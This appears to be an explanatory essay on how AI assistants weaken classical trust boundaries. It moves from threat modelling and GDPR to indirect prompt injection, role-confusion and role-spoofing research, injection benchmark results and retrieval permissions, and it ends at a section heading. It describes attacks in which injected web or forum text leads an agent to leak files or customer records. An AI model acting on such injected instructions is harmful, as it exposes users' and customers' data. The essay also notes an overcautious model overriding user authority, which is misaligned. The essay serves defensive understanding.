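# How AI Systems Weaken Trust Boundaries and Enlarge the Attack Surface

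## What trust boundaries are and how secure development uses them

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that its designers trust to different degrees, and where the system should check them. A bank's login page sits on such a boundary, because anybody with a browser can reach it and the bank's software must decide what may pass through to the account records. Programmers have organised the security of their systems around these points for decades. The subject has become pressing again because companies now connect language models, the programs behind chatbots, to email, documents, databases and the open web all at once, which makes the boundaries much harder to locate.

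A trust zone is a part of a system whose components share one level of trust and one set of permissions. Microsoft's training page *Understand threat modeling* describes the standard layout: users on the internet, a firewall at the edge of the network, web servers in a "DMZ" (a part of the network that outsiders can reach but that has little access inward), application servers in a protected network, and database servers in a highly restricted one. Each step inward crosses a trust boundary. A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put data in, get data out or cause an action. Examples include an open network port, a file-upload form and an address that accepts email.

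Two Microsoft documents differ on what must happen when data or calls cross a trust boundary. *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* requires authentication (establishing who is calling), authorisation (establishing that the caller may do this) and validation (establishing that the data has the expected form) for every data flow across a boundary. *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* is less strict, saying that calls across a boundary "often" need authentication and authorisation, and that data may need validation or may not be allowed to cross at all, as with some health records. Under either version, someone must know that a crossing exists before they can put a check there.

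### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Designers find trust-boundary crossings by drawing a data-flow diagram. A circle stands for a running program, two parallel lines for a data store such as a file or database, an arrow for data in motion, and a rectangle for an "interactor" (a person or outside service at the edge of the system). For security work, designers add dotted lines to mark the trust boundaries. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, acknowledges that these lines are the most subjective part of the diagram.

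The team then goes through the diagram element by element, looking for six kinds of threat whose initials spell STRIDE. Each kind violates a different security property, and not every kind applies to every element.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Property at stake | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | Authentication | Interactors, programs |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity | Data flows, data stores, programs |
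| Repudiation | Acts, then denies having acted | Non-repudiation | Interactors, programs |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | Confidentiality | Data flows, data stores, programs |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Availability | Data flows, data stores, programs |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights it should not have | Authorisation | Programs |

The article's worked example is a company whose salespeople send accounting files over the internet to a central server, which turns them into weekly reports. In its diagram, one arrow per salesperson crosses the boundary between laptop and server. An attacker could read or alter the files in transit, or block the server on the last day of a quarter, when a delay would do the most harm. An attacker who impersonated the collecting program could gather everything the salespeople submit. Another arrow,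 from the analysis program to its database, lies wholly inside the boundary. Hernan and colleagues list it at a lower priority rather than ignoring it, as a strict theorist would, because the database may turn out to be on another machine, which would mean the boundary is in the wrong place.

Before going through these threats, Hernan and colleagues redrew their first diagram and removed all the detail from the salespeople's side. An attacker doesn't have to run the company's software, so the server's designers should treat everything on that side as an unknown outsider. They write that a trust boundary means "you don't trust what's on the other side".

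Hernan and colleagues admit that a team can use the method to secure every component against spoofing without showing that the assembled system resists it. Threats often appear only "when systems are joined to create larger systems", because joining them violates an assumption behind one of the parts. Their example is a program that was not designed for the internet but is later connected to it. This caveat applies especially to AI platforms, which consist almost entirely of joined systems.

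### The stages of the SDL

Threat modelling is one task within a secure development lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for each stage of building software, from requirements to incident response. Microsoft developed the best-known version after a series of "security pushes" in 2002, and *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it works.

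During the requirements phase, a product team gets a security adviser, sets its security objectives and works out how its product will fit with other software. During design, the team identifies the components that must work correctly for the product to be secure, documents the attack surface, and models threats to each component, starting from the interfaces through which someone could reach each asset. During implementation, the team follows coding standards, reviews code, and uses automated scanners and fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see what breaks. During verification, the team repeats the reviews and tests on the finished code while users try a beta version. An independent team carries out a Final Security Review two to six months before completion. After release, during the servicing phase, the company evaluates vulnerability reports, issues updates and investigates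 why it missed the vulnerabilities.

The design stage depends most on the team being able to draw boundaries in advance, because the team must know the interfaces before it can model the threats to each one. Implementation and verification also depend on this, since testers target the threats in the model and engineers have to build or configure a fuzzing tool for each file format and network protocol. The final review also requires the boundaries to stay fixed, because Lipner and Howard want the software to be stable by then, with few changes left except security fixes. Requirements work depends less on boundaries known in advance, and servicing depends on them least because it is based on the premise that the earlier stages missed some vulnerabilities.

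The SDL deliberately emphasized design, and Microsoft's central security team ranked threat modelling as the most valuable element of the process. Early results were good. In the two years after the release of IIS 6, the web server in Windows Server 2003, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for it, which concerned a component that is off by default. Lipner and Howard still thought it premature to claim conclusively that the SDL improved security.

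Trust boundaries can change during secure development. Lipner and Howard describe a spiral in which teams return to requirements and design while they write code. By March 2024, Microsoft was describing a "continuous SDL", with frequent automated measurement, for services that ship daily or several times a day. Its training material also calls for an updated threat model whenever developers add a new integration. But developers must make the changes to the boundaries themselves, in a form that somebody can review. That condition fails if a language model picks the next data flow while the system is running. Microsoft has begun to revise its SDL with such systems in mind.

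### Three classical checks

A parameterised database query keeps commands and data apart by sending them through separate channels. Suppose a web form lets staff look up a customer by name. A vulnerable program pastes whatever the user typed into the text of a database command. Input that contains pieces of the database's command language can then change what the command does, an attack known as SQL injection. A program that uses a parameterised query sends the command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE name = ?`, and supplies the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the value, so the value cannot alter the structure, whatever characters it contains, and nobody has to recognise a malicious name.

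Access control lists specify who may do what. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines such a list as one that names the "principals" authorised to access an object. A principal is an entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use, usually a user account or a program's account. Listing every employee for every file is tedious, so most organisations also define roles, which are named sets of permissions, such as "support staff", that an administrator assigns by job. When a request arrives, the system looks up the principal and allows or refuses the action.

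This check ends once the principal has read the data. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term confinement for the harder problem of letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release it. Ordinary business software seldom attempts confinement and relies instead on each program doing a fixed job that its developers have inspected.

Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the permissions its task needs. A reporting program that can only read the sales table cannot delete it, even if an attacker takes over the program. The rule limits what an intruder gains from a break-in but does not prevent the break-in. It is one of several design principles from the same 1975 paper, which Hernan and colleagues condense into slogans. "Total mediation" becomes "Check everything, every time", and "least common mechanism" becomes a warning about shared resources. Least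 privilege requires someone to describe the task beforehand. That is easy for a reporting program, but an assistant's task is whatever its user asks next, and how small its set of permissions can be is an open question.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Data-protection law also relies on these divisions. The checks above keep out people who have no right to the data, but the law also restrains organisations that hold it rightfully. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the two relevant principles in Article 5(1).

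Point (b), purpose limitation, requires that personal data be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and "not further processed in a ...". Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible, subject to safeguards. Point (c), data minimisation, requires that the data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for "the purposes for which they are processed". Under Article 5(2), the organisation in charge of the processing must show that it complies. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* explains that the organisation must also tell people the purpose when it obtains their data.

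The EU is revising the regulation. An April 2026 draft from the Council of the EU would treat scientific research as a compatible purpose without a further test. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states had agreed on a position on the wider package, but that the EU institutions still had to negotiate with each other.

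Separate systems made both principles easier to enforce. A company might keep one database for payroll and another for customer support. Only the payroll application can log in to the payroll database, and only payroll staff can open the application. Restricting the accounts therefore limits what the data is used for, and no program has to evaluate the purpose of each request. If the marketing department wants the data, it has to request a new account or an export, which someone can refuse.

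Data minimisation works in a similar way. Designers decide which fields a form contains and which fields an interface between two systems returns. An interface that returns more fields than the receiving program requires is one of Microsoft's standard examples of information disclosure, so security and privacy reviewers would both object to it. These controls were imperfect, since employees could export data to spreadsheets that did not record why it was collected. Still, using data for an incompatible purpose usually took a deliberate step, which often left a trace.

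### Language models and the software around them

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a given text. Its context window is the single sequence of text it processes to produce its next output. The operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents all go into that sequence, so parameterised queries have no direct counterpart in language models.

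Retrieval means searching a store of documents and copying the matching passages into the context window, so that the model can answer from material that was not in its training data. A tool call is a structured request by the model for an action, such as sending a message or querying a database. The harness is the software that assembles the model's context window and carries out its tool calls. A connector links the platform to an outside system and holds the credentials for it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, making tool calls and processing their results until a task is done.

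*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of such agents, breaks the loop into planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the stored state. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts for the attacker. The attacker only has to publish the content where the platform will pick it up, and needs no account on the platform or contact with the person using it.

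### One office, drawn twice

A support employee at a hypothetical software company uses five applications. A data-flow diagram shows each application separately, with its own boundary.

| Application | Who can put text into it | Check at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | A filter screens incoming mail; the employee's login opens the mailbox |
| Shared files | Employees, folder by folder | An access control list on each folder; sensitivity labels, which mark how confidential a file is |
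| Customer records | Support and sales staff | Login by role; fixed forms that send parameterised queries |
| Public support forum | Anyone who registers | The forum software validates posts and reserves official replies for staff accounts |
| Web | Anyone who publishes a page | The browser keeps a page's code away from other sites and from the employee's files |

No arrow connects one drawing to another. If a line from a customer's record appears in a forum reply, the employee put it there, and she could see where it came from and who would read it. She is the check on every flow between the applications. She may paste text into the wrong window or be persuaded to act by a fraudulent email, but she knows when an email comes from a stranger.

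Now the company buys an office assistant. It installs five connectors, one per application, and gives each of them the employee's permissions. The assistant can read from all five systems, and it can also send mail, save files, update records, post on the forum and request web pages. The new diagram has one circle in the middle, with five arrows running in and five running out. Five systems make twenty ordered pairs of source and destination, and text can now travel from any system to any other without anybody copying it. The web is also a destination because a page request includes an address, which can carry data.

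The old checks are still in place. The records database checks the login, and the forum checks that the account belongs to staff. Both verify that a valid account is making a permitted request, but not which text led to the request. Suppose a stranger posts a message containing instructions on the forum, and the employee asks the assistant to answer the day's open questions. The harness copies the post into the context window, and the model follows the instructions. One connector fetches a customer's record, and another publishes it in a reply. Both requests pass because the employee is allowed to read that record and post on the forum. The failure is in the flow of data from the database to the forum, which used to go through the employee and now goes through the context window.

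### Microsoft's claim

In a February 2026 blog post on its SDL, *Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world*, Microsoft wrote that conventional software operates within clear trust boundaries, but "AI systems collapse these boundaries" by "blending structured and unstructured data, tools, APIs, and agents into a single platform". (An API is an interface through which one program calls another.) According to Microsoft, this greatly enlarges the attack surface, because unsafe input can now enter through prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, memory and external interfaces. It also makes purpose limitation and data minimisation far harder to enforce.

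The post gives hypothetical examples but no measurements or incidents, and Microsoft sells products for securing AI. The post also makes the boundaries in older software sound clearer than they were. Hernan and colleagues, writing about Microsoft's own method, called them subjective. Microsoft's general SDL page lists AI applications among the software its approach covers, which suggests that at least some of the old boundaries survive.

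Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the milder verb "blur", and they still draw trust boundaries on an agentic system. One separates the model's output from whatever executes it, and another lies where web pages, emails and uploaded documents enter the context window.

"Collapse" could therefore mean that no component can still identify which trust zone a piece of text came from, which makes a check impossible. It could also mean that the crossing has moved and nobody has yet built a check at the new place, a serious fault, but one engineers can repair. The two readings call for different remedies, and the correct reading may differ among the twenty routes through the office assistant. Microsoft's claim holds in its strong form for a given route only if no component on that route can both establish where the data came from and stop it from going further.

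## Instructions and data in one context window

All twenty routes through the office assistant include the model's context window. When the harness adds text to the window, it has a record of which connector delivered that text. Whether the record can help stop an attack after that depends on how the harness writes the record into the sequence and what the model has learned to do with it.

### From separate messages to one sequence

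Suppose the support employee asks the assistant to summarise a web page about a rival product. The harness keeps a list of separate messages. One holds the system text, in which the operator describes the assistant's job and its limits, and another holds the employee's request. The model responds with a tool call, a connector fetches the page, and the harness adds the page to the list. Every message has a role field set to "system", "user" or "tool". The harness fills in this field and nothing on a web page can change it, so at this stage the separation is as firm as in any conventional program.

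A language model accepts only a single sequence, so the software joins the messages according to a chat template, a fixed set of formatting rules. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which each message starts with an opening marker and the name of its role, followed by the content and a closing marker. A tokenizer then cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. The markers, called special tokens, have their own reserved numbers. If a web page contains the same characters as a marker, the tokenizer turns them into several ordinary tokens, so nobody can insert a real marker by writing one on a page.

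The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The model's output goes into the same sequence under the role "assistant", and models that reason before answering have another role for their reasoning. After an hour's work, the sequence may hold the operator's instructions, several requests, dozens of tool results and the model's notes.

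Role tags began as a formatting convention, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). Early models often followed a question with another question, so people typed labels for a questioner and an answerer to get a reply. Developers later replaced the typed labels with tags that only software inserts, and added roles as needed. The tags now also have to convey how much authority a piece of text has.

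A model has to learn that authority, so developers train it on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that Wallace and colleagues proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The operator's system text outranks the user, and the user outranks anything that arrives through a tool. The model should use text under the tool role to inform its answer but never follow orders in it. Developers use conversations in which the sources conflict, such as one where a retrieved page contains an order, and train the model to give the response that the higher-ranked source asked for. After enough examples, the model ignores most orders of this kind. But the ranking exists only as a tendency in the model's learned parameters, and no code compares the ranks when the model runs.

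### Why a parameterised query is different

Role tags resemble parameterised queries, which send the user's value to the database separately from the command. In both cases, software marks what came from outside, and an outsider cannot forge the mark. But a database never interprets the value as part of the command, whereas a language model uses every token, whatever its tag, to compute the next one.

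A database can look up a customer just by comparing names, but a model can't summarise a page without letting the page's text influence what it writes. Attackers exploit that influence. So while the software guarantees that the text is labelled accurately, only training makes the model act on the label.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the resemblance between the two attacks misleads security professionals. SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old, belongs to a family of faults in which a system executes data as instructions. Engineers fixed these faults at the root by enforcing a separation between the two, and some processors now tag regions of memory according to their purpose. Engineers can't fix a language model this way, because inside it "there is only ever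 'next token'". Detecting injections, training models to favour instructions over data, and highlighting which text is data all try to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that outsiders can always induce to misuse its privileges. Developers can then only reduce the risk and must accept what remains. They can mark outside text as data, which makes attacks harder, and log failed tool calls, since an attacker usually needs several tries. They should be wary of filters that block known phrases, because attacks can be rephrased endlessly, and of any product whose seller claims to "stop" injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases faster than they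 adopted protections, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers embed language models in the same way.

One step in this argument is weaker than the rest, because a program that only predicts the next token can still make its prediction depend on the role tag. Edelman and colleagues point out that a very small, two-layer network could track roles perfectly by looking back to the latest special token and reading the role name after it. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out a reliable boundary, and David C is accordingly cautious, saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Whether training produces such a mechanism is a question for experiments.

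### Role confusion

A model may resist injections because it tracks the role of each passage, in which case it would ignore an order on a web page however the attacker phrased it. Or it may have learned what common attacks look like, in which case an unfamiliar one would get through. Ye and colleagues built a tool to tell these two explanations apart.

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to estimate some property of the token, in this case its role. To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took passages of general web text and tagged each passage in turn as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the words were identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only from the tag's effect on the numbers. In ordinary conversations, text under the user tag usually also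 sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn the style instead of the tag. The probe outputs a probability for each role. "Userness", for example, is the probability that the model represents a token as the user's.

The researchers first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. With correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on the reasoning role, while the user's text and the final answers scored 3% and 5%. Then they removed all the tags. A probe that had learned only to detect tags should have failed, but the reasoning still scored 83%. Putting the entire conversation inside user tags also made almost no difference. The reasoning scored 85% again, and its Userness was only 2%.

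The pattern held across four models and 200 real conversations. When Ye and colleagues placed user-written text under the tool tag, as in an indirect prompt injection, its Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and its score for the tool role never passed 20%. Writing style and role tags have the same kind of effect in these models, but the effect of style is stronger, and an attacker can control the style of a web page but not its tag.

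To test whether this confusion matters for security, the researchers asked an agent with access to a file of secrets to summarise a web page. The page contained an order to send the file to an outside server. They kept the wording of the order fixed, wrote 212 framings for it, some of which presented it as the user's, and sampled 1,000 attempts. They then grouped the attempts by the Userness of the order itself, excluding the framing. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group, and the rate rose almost steadily to 70% in the highest. Userness predicted success even among framings that claimed the same role.

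Ye and colleagues extended the finding to commercial models by planting text that imitated a model's private reasoning, either in a user's message or on a web page. On web pages, ordinary injections succeeded against most models in 0% to 2% of attempts, and those with imitation reasoning in 56% to 70%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers had another model rewrite the text in a neutral style with the same argument, the success rate in users' messages fell from 61% to 10%.

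This rewriting test is good evidence that style causes the failures, because the researchers changed the style and kept the argument. The rise from 2% to 70% is somewhat weaker evidence of cause, because a framing that raises Userness might also make the order more persuasive in a way the probe does not capture. The probes also need access to a model's internals, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on four downloadable models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the largest commercial models have the same internal structure.

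### Forged structure

Ye and colleagues attributed role confusion mainly to style. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues showed that layout matters too. They studied role spoofing, in which text from a tool impersonates the user, either by sounding like a user or by imitating the chat template's markers. The tokenizer turns the imitation markers into ordinary tokens, so they would not affect a model that relied on the real markers.

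To separate the two cues, the researchers gave models a conversation and asked whether a snippet in it came from a tool. One version put text in a user's or an assistant's style inside a message with a different role, with no false markers. The other put false markers around random web text that had no recognisable style. Models differed in which version misled them. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about misplaced styles but failed on false markers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more errors with misplaced styles.

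Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer network in stages that mimic commercial practice, and their results suggest how such differences arise. After the network had learned to follow conversations, it identified roles by their content, so a false style misled it but false markers alone did not. The researchers then trained it on examples of style-based attacks with correct responses. It learned to resist those attacks but began to be misled by false markers, because training had moved it from one unreliable cue to another. Both cues give the right answer in ordinary conversations, so nothing in the training data had favoured the reliable method.

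The same thing happened in a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning against either kind of attack worked very well on new examples of that kind but carried over poorly to the other. Training on false markers gave no protection against misplaced styles. A developer who trains against every known attack may therefore get excellent scores from a model that still lacks a general way to tell who wrote what.

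The researchers also used the harness's accurate role labels to detect spoofing. They trained probes to estimate roles using conversations made of random tokens, which have no style to learn from, then compared the probes' estimates with the true roles. If a probe classifies part of a web page as the user's words, software can flag it. The method separated spoofed from clean conversations almost perfectly and outperformed probes trained directly on examples of attacks, but it cannot catch an injection that doesn't impersonate anybody. Edelman and colleagues concede that future models may learn to resist the attacks in their paper, but they consider adding more cases to the training data a brittle remedy.

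### Measured robustness

Attack success rates show how much training has helped despite these weaknesses. They are easy to misread because each depends on who attacked, how many times, in what setting, and whether the developer had added safeguards around the model.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, worked with government institutes from the UK and the US and several AI developers to run a large public competition in attacking AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and operating a computer screen. In each attempt, the participant controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email or a file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer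 gave the user no hint of it.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack. More capable models were only slightly more robust. A skilled attacker would do better than these averages, which include beginners' failed experiments. The results are therefore not an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, although Dziemian and colleagues describe them as one because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The success rate is also much higher, at about 13%, when only the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging are counted. Participants could try an attack and look at the response before deciding whether to submit it.

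The rate for Opus 4.5 without added safeguards depends heavily on the test, and two other tests gave results well above 0.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 4.7% for a single attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the model failed 8.0% of the time as a browser agent facing an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work. With the company's improved safeguards, that rate was 1.4%.

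Fixed collections of attacks tend to overstate a model's security, because developers can train against them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, is the standard reference on this problem. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that attackers who adapt to a defence can easily defeat defences previously reported to have stopped every attack. Ye and colleagues cite it for human testers who reached a 100% attack success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

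Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, also refers to that work. It begins with a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Gray Swan selected these attacks from a later competition because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts. Opus 5 was tested without added safeguards. Rival models were tested through their public services, which may include safeguards, yet attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded 16.5% of the time against the best of them, Muse Spark.

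The card then gives results for attackers who improve with practice, with and without Anthropic's additional protections. In the coding and screen tests, the protection is probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. In the browser test, it is "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The table shows results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached |
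|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

News coverage such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* focused on the zero failures in the browser test, but that result was for the model and its safeguards together. The model alone failed in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and how much even a true zero would prove depends on the test. The coding result also calls for caution. Gray Swan's automated attacker adapted to Opus 5 in the screen test, but in the coding test it only reused what it had learned from practising on earlier models.

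OpenAI added injection results to its GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol, one of the model's three versions, failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool responses succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol did worst on these hidden attacks but best on the Gray Swan benchmark, with 20.0% over 15 attempts compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The ranking of models, even those from a single company, can therefore depend on which attacks are used.

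Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. It reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test the company published, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Digital Matters discusses this weakness at length in *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) but found no figure for the size of the decline.

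The two statements are compatible because the Opus 5 card defines a prompt injection as an instruction hidden in a tool result. When the support employee copies a customer's email into the chat, the email arrives under the user tag. The tag correctly identifies who sent the message but not who wrote the email, so a model that follows role tags faithfully has no reason to distrust it. Better role tracking might make this problem worse, although nobody has shown that it explains the decline in Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to mark pasted text as such, which restores the distinction between the user's own words and text copied from elsewhere.

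Outside testers have also attacked some current models with far higher success rates than the developers report. Edelman and colleagues did so using spoofed user messages.

### What fifteen attempts add up to

The Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 seem inconsistent. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.002 and *k* = 15, this gives 3.0%, but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding explains part of the gap, since the true single-attempt rate could be as low as 0.15%, but even that would give 2.2%. The gap is wider for models with higher rates.

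| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. The single-attempt rate averages some scenarios where attacks often work with many where they almost never do. Further attempts add almost no successes in the hard scenarios and mostly repeat earlier ones in the easy scenarios, so the total is lower than it would be if attempts were independent.

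In Anthropic's screen test, the attacker made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 across 14 scenarios and succeeded about 15 times, always in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen, for an average of 0.54%. Similar clustering could account for the Gray Swan result. If all the successes fell in one of the 28 scenarios, the rate there would be 5.6% per attempt and 58% over 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate would then average 2.1% across the whole benchmark. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but a benchmark with a low average can still include a scenario where repeated attempts often succeed.

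A company with an AI platform therefore can't infer much about its own installation from a low average attack success rate. Its combination of tools and tasks may be one of the many that withstand the attacks, or it may be the one that doesn't. A real attacker may also learn from each failure, which would further increase the number of successful attacks, and a benchmark of fixed attacks doesn't capture this.

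### Whether a learned boundary can be good enough

The pace of improvement is the best argument for relying on training. In the browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8, whose card dates from May 2026, to 3.70% for Opus 5 two months later. Companies already accept imperfect barriers, including employees who sometimes believe a fraudulent email, and an assistant could be acceptable on the same terms once its failures are rare and minor enough. Researchers are also trying to build roles more firmly into the models, for instance by attaching a role signal to every token or giving each role its own input stream. Edelman and colleagues note that researchers have reported better resistance with such methods but have not tested it against forged markers.

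The opposing argument is that a failure rate means something different when an adversary chooses the inputs. An engineer can estimate how many hard disks will fail by multiplying the failure rate by the number of disks, because nobody is searching for the conditions that break them. Attackers do search for inputs that make an AI system fail, and each attempt takes little effort. As Anthropic observes, a single injection on a public page can reach every agent that processes the page. If 10,000 agents processed it and the 0.2% rate held, 20 would carry out the attacker's instruction.

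A learned boundary can also shift unintentionally. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, resistance to instructions in pasted text declined while other scores held steady or improved. A parameterised query, by contrast, gives the same guarantee after every database upgrade. Ye and colleagues point out another problem with training a model to recognise more attacks. A model that learns to distrust requests to upload files must also distrust them when they come from the user, so its own judgement of what is acceptable begins to replace the user's authority.

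For actions that are hard to undo, such as posting a customer's record on a public forum, these objections seem decisive. Test results cannot establish a limit on what an untried attack might achieve, and a security reviewer cannot inspect a tendency the way she can inspect a rule. The company also does not have to rely on the tendency alone. The harness still holds the role field for every message, so software outside the model could refuse a tool call whatever the model had been led to request.

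But enforcement of that kind cannot protect the content of an answer. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and an injection in a marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. A rule could stop the agent from changing the mailbox, but it could not detect the omission, because the model has to decide which emails are urgent after reading the attacker's text.

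## Retrieval: documents with different owners and labels in one answer

A context window holds only a small part of what a company has written, so software has to choose which text the model processes. In the office assistant, a retrieval system selects this text from the mailbox and shared files. To answer one question, it can put a colleague's draft, a confidential contract and a stranger's email in the same context window, although each came from a place with its own rules.

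### How a passage reaches the context window

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program reads each document through a connector and splits it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, since a whole contract would take up space with mostly irrelevant text. An embedding model, a smaller neural network, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It is trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings, so "annual leave" and "holiday entitlement" end up close together even though they share no words. The index stores each vector with the passage's text and whatever facts about the original document the designers chose to keep.

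When the support employee asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector *q*. The search compares *q* with each stored vector *v*, usually by cosine similarity, (*q* · *v*) / (|*q*| |*v*|), which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The harness copies the highest-scoring passages, say ten, into the context window with the question, and the model writes an answer from the combined text.

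Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, retrieves material from a user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Microsoft has not published the details of Copilot's search engine, so Ravia assumes that it compares vectors.

Splitting documents into passages matters for security because the index stores each passage outside the document's original folder. The access control list, sensitivity label and author's name belong to the document, and a passage has them only if the indexing program copied them. Similarity scores also ignore authorship, so anyone who can add a document to the store may get its text into the answer.

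### Checking permissions early or late

One way to enforce permissions is to copy each document's access control list into the index when building it. The search then skips any passage whose list does not include the user or one of her groups. This is fast because the permissions are stored with the passages, but the copied lists can become outdated. If a manager removes the user from a project folder at 9 a.m. and the index refreshes at midnight, she can still get answers from that folder for fifteen hours.

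The alternative is to check permissions at query time. The software searches first, then checks with the file system whether the user may open each match. This uses current permissions, but it delays every answer and may leave too few passages. Suppose the employee may open 2% of the company's passages, the assistant needs ten, and permissions are unrelated to relevance. The software must then check about 500 candidates on average (10 / 0.02). If it checks only the top 20, there is about a two-thirds chance that she may open none of them (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Designers can speed this up by saving the file system's replies for later questions, but saved replies also go out of date.

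A sensible design uses both methods. The stored lists narrow the search, and the file system then confirms that the user can access the ten remaining passages. Revoked permissions take effect immediately, though each search requires ten extra checks. Newly granted permissions don't take effect until the index refreshes, which delays access but exposes nothing. The system doesn't check access again after the harness inserts a passage, so the text may stay in the conversation after the user loses access to the file.

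Neither method can detect an incorrect list. If someone mistakenly shares a folder of salary reviews with the whole company, both will approve any employee's request for it.

### Labels on generated text

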